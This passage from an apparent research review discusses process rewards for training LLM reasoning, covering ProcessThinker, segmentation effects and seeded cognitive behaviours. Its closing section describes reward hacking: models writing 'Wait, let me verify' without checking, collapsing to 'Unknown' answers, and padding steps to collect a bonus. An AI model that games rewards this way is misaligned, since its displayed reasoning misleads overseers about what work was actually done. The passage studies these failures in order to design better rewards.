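Process rewards can fail to help even when the steps are clearly defined. In the deductive reasoning experiments mentioned earlier, no way of dividing the traces gave a useful process reward, not even explicit tags. The linear-algebra problems had unusually clear units, because the instructions asked for each step to work out the price of a single restaurant dish. The researchers also tried applying the answer reward only to the answer's tokens and giving the reasoning a separate process reward.

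The paper gives no figures for these attempts, so we can't tell how close any of them came to working. The problems were also difficult to train on. With GRPO and no step rewards, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every linear-algebra problem, which was right only for the half that had no solution.

Adding a complete correct trace to each group of responses worked much better. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 50.0% to 99.3%, though the other two models reached only 60.6% and 65.7%. This method doesn't divide traces into steps, so the results suggest that the models needed correct examples more than a better way to divide traces.

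The researchers did not try process rewards based on rollouts or on confidence in the known correct answer, so the negative result doesn't directly contradict MRT or SWAP.

Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, used rollouts to compute step rewards, which helped. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about videos. First, a larger model rewrote existing traces with a pair of tags around each step, and the Qwen model learned to write in this format. During reinforcement learning, they sampled four continuations after each step. The process reward was the average success rate of these continuations over at most six steps.

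| Training | Average accuracy on four video benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.30 |
| Tagged format only | 53.83 |
| Tagged format, then answer reward | 57.55 |
| Tagged format, then both rewards | 57.91 |
| Tagged format, then process reward | 59.72 |

The process reward beat the answer reward on all four benchmarks. But it also used up to 24 extra continuations for each response, while the answer reward used none. A fairer comparison would give the answer reward the same compute by using larger groups of responses, especially since each group had only four.

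The reward depends on every step, but it is reduced to one number for the whole response before GRPO uses it, so all the tokens in a response still share the same advantage. The improvement may therefore come from a less noisy estimate of each response's quality, not from crediting steps differently.

Wu and colleagues list sensitivity to segmentation as a limitation but don't test other ways of dividing the trace. Under their formula, if the success rate is 0.5 after the first step and 1 after the second, the reward is 0.75. If the model splits the second step into three and the success rate is 1 after each part, the reward rises to 0.875, even though the reasoning is the same. Using advantages would avoid this problem, because the advantages of the three parts would add up to that of the original step.

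### Showing the model how to check

Researchers can also use descriptive labels in training before reinforcement learning begins. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) compared two small models on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. After the same reinforcement learning, the Qwen model improved far more than the Llama model.

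Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' reasoning: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed them before reinforcement learning, while Llama mostly didn't. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours and then trained it with reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked about as well as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the behaviours.

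This is better evidence than a correlation between labels and accuracy, because the researchers changed the behaviours and measured the results. It also shows that labels can be useful in training without exact boundaries. The labels helped to choose which examples the model saw, and the later reward depended on the final answer, so nobody had to decide where a check ended or how much credit it deserved.

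The result with wrong solutions probably depends on this second stage. The examples made checking and backtracking common enough for the model to try them, and reinforcement learning could then favour the attempts that led to right answers. Rewarding the behaviours themselves would remove this safeguard, since a useless check would get the same reward as a useful one.

### Markers without the work

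A model rewarded for checking could learn to write "Wait, let me verify" and then repeat its previous result. An annotator, or a classifier trained on labels, might still count this as verification.

These studies don't measure whether models learn to do this, but they contain three related cases. The models that answered "Unknown" to every linear-algebra problem had learned the response without learning to recognise when a problem had no solution, which the reward was meant to teach. In *ProcessThinker*, learning to write tagged steps lowered average accuracy by about 2.5 points, so a model can adopt the format of careful reasoning without becoming more accurate. In *ScalePRM*, models wrote needless sub-steps.

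Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of padding. Their model gets a bonus for using more steps, up to a limit, and a penalty of the same size if the average success rate is below 0.5. With the process reward alone, the two cancel out on difficult problems. On problems the model usually solves, it still gets the bonus for dividing its work into more steps.

Scores based on changes in confidence are harder to exploit in this way. An extra "Wait" creates another thought for MRT to measure, but it adds no progress unless the text around it makes a right answer more likely. Marker words don't affect where steps begin in SWAP. A direct test would compare a model rewarded for labelled checks with one rewarded only for answers, and measure how often a check in each model's traces corrects a mistake.
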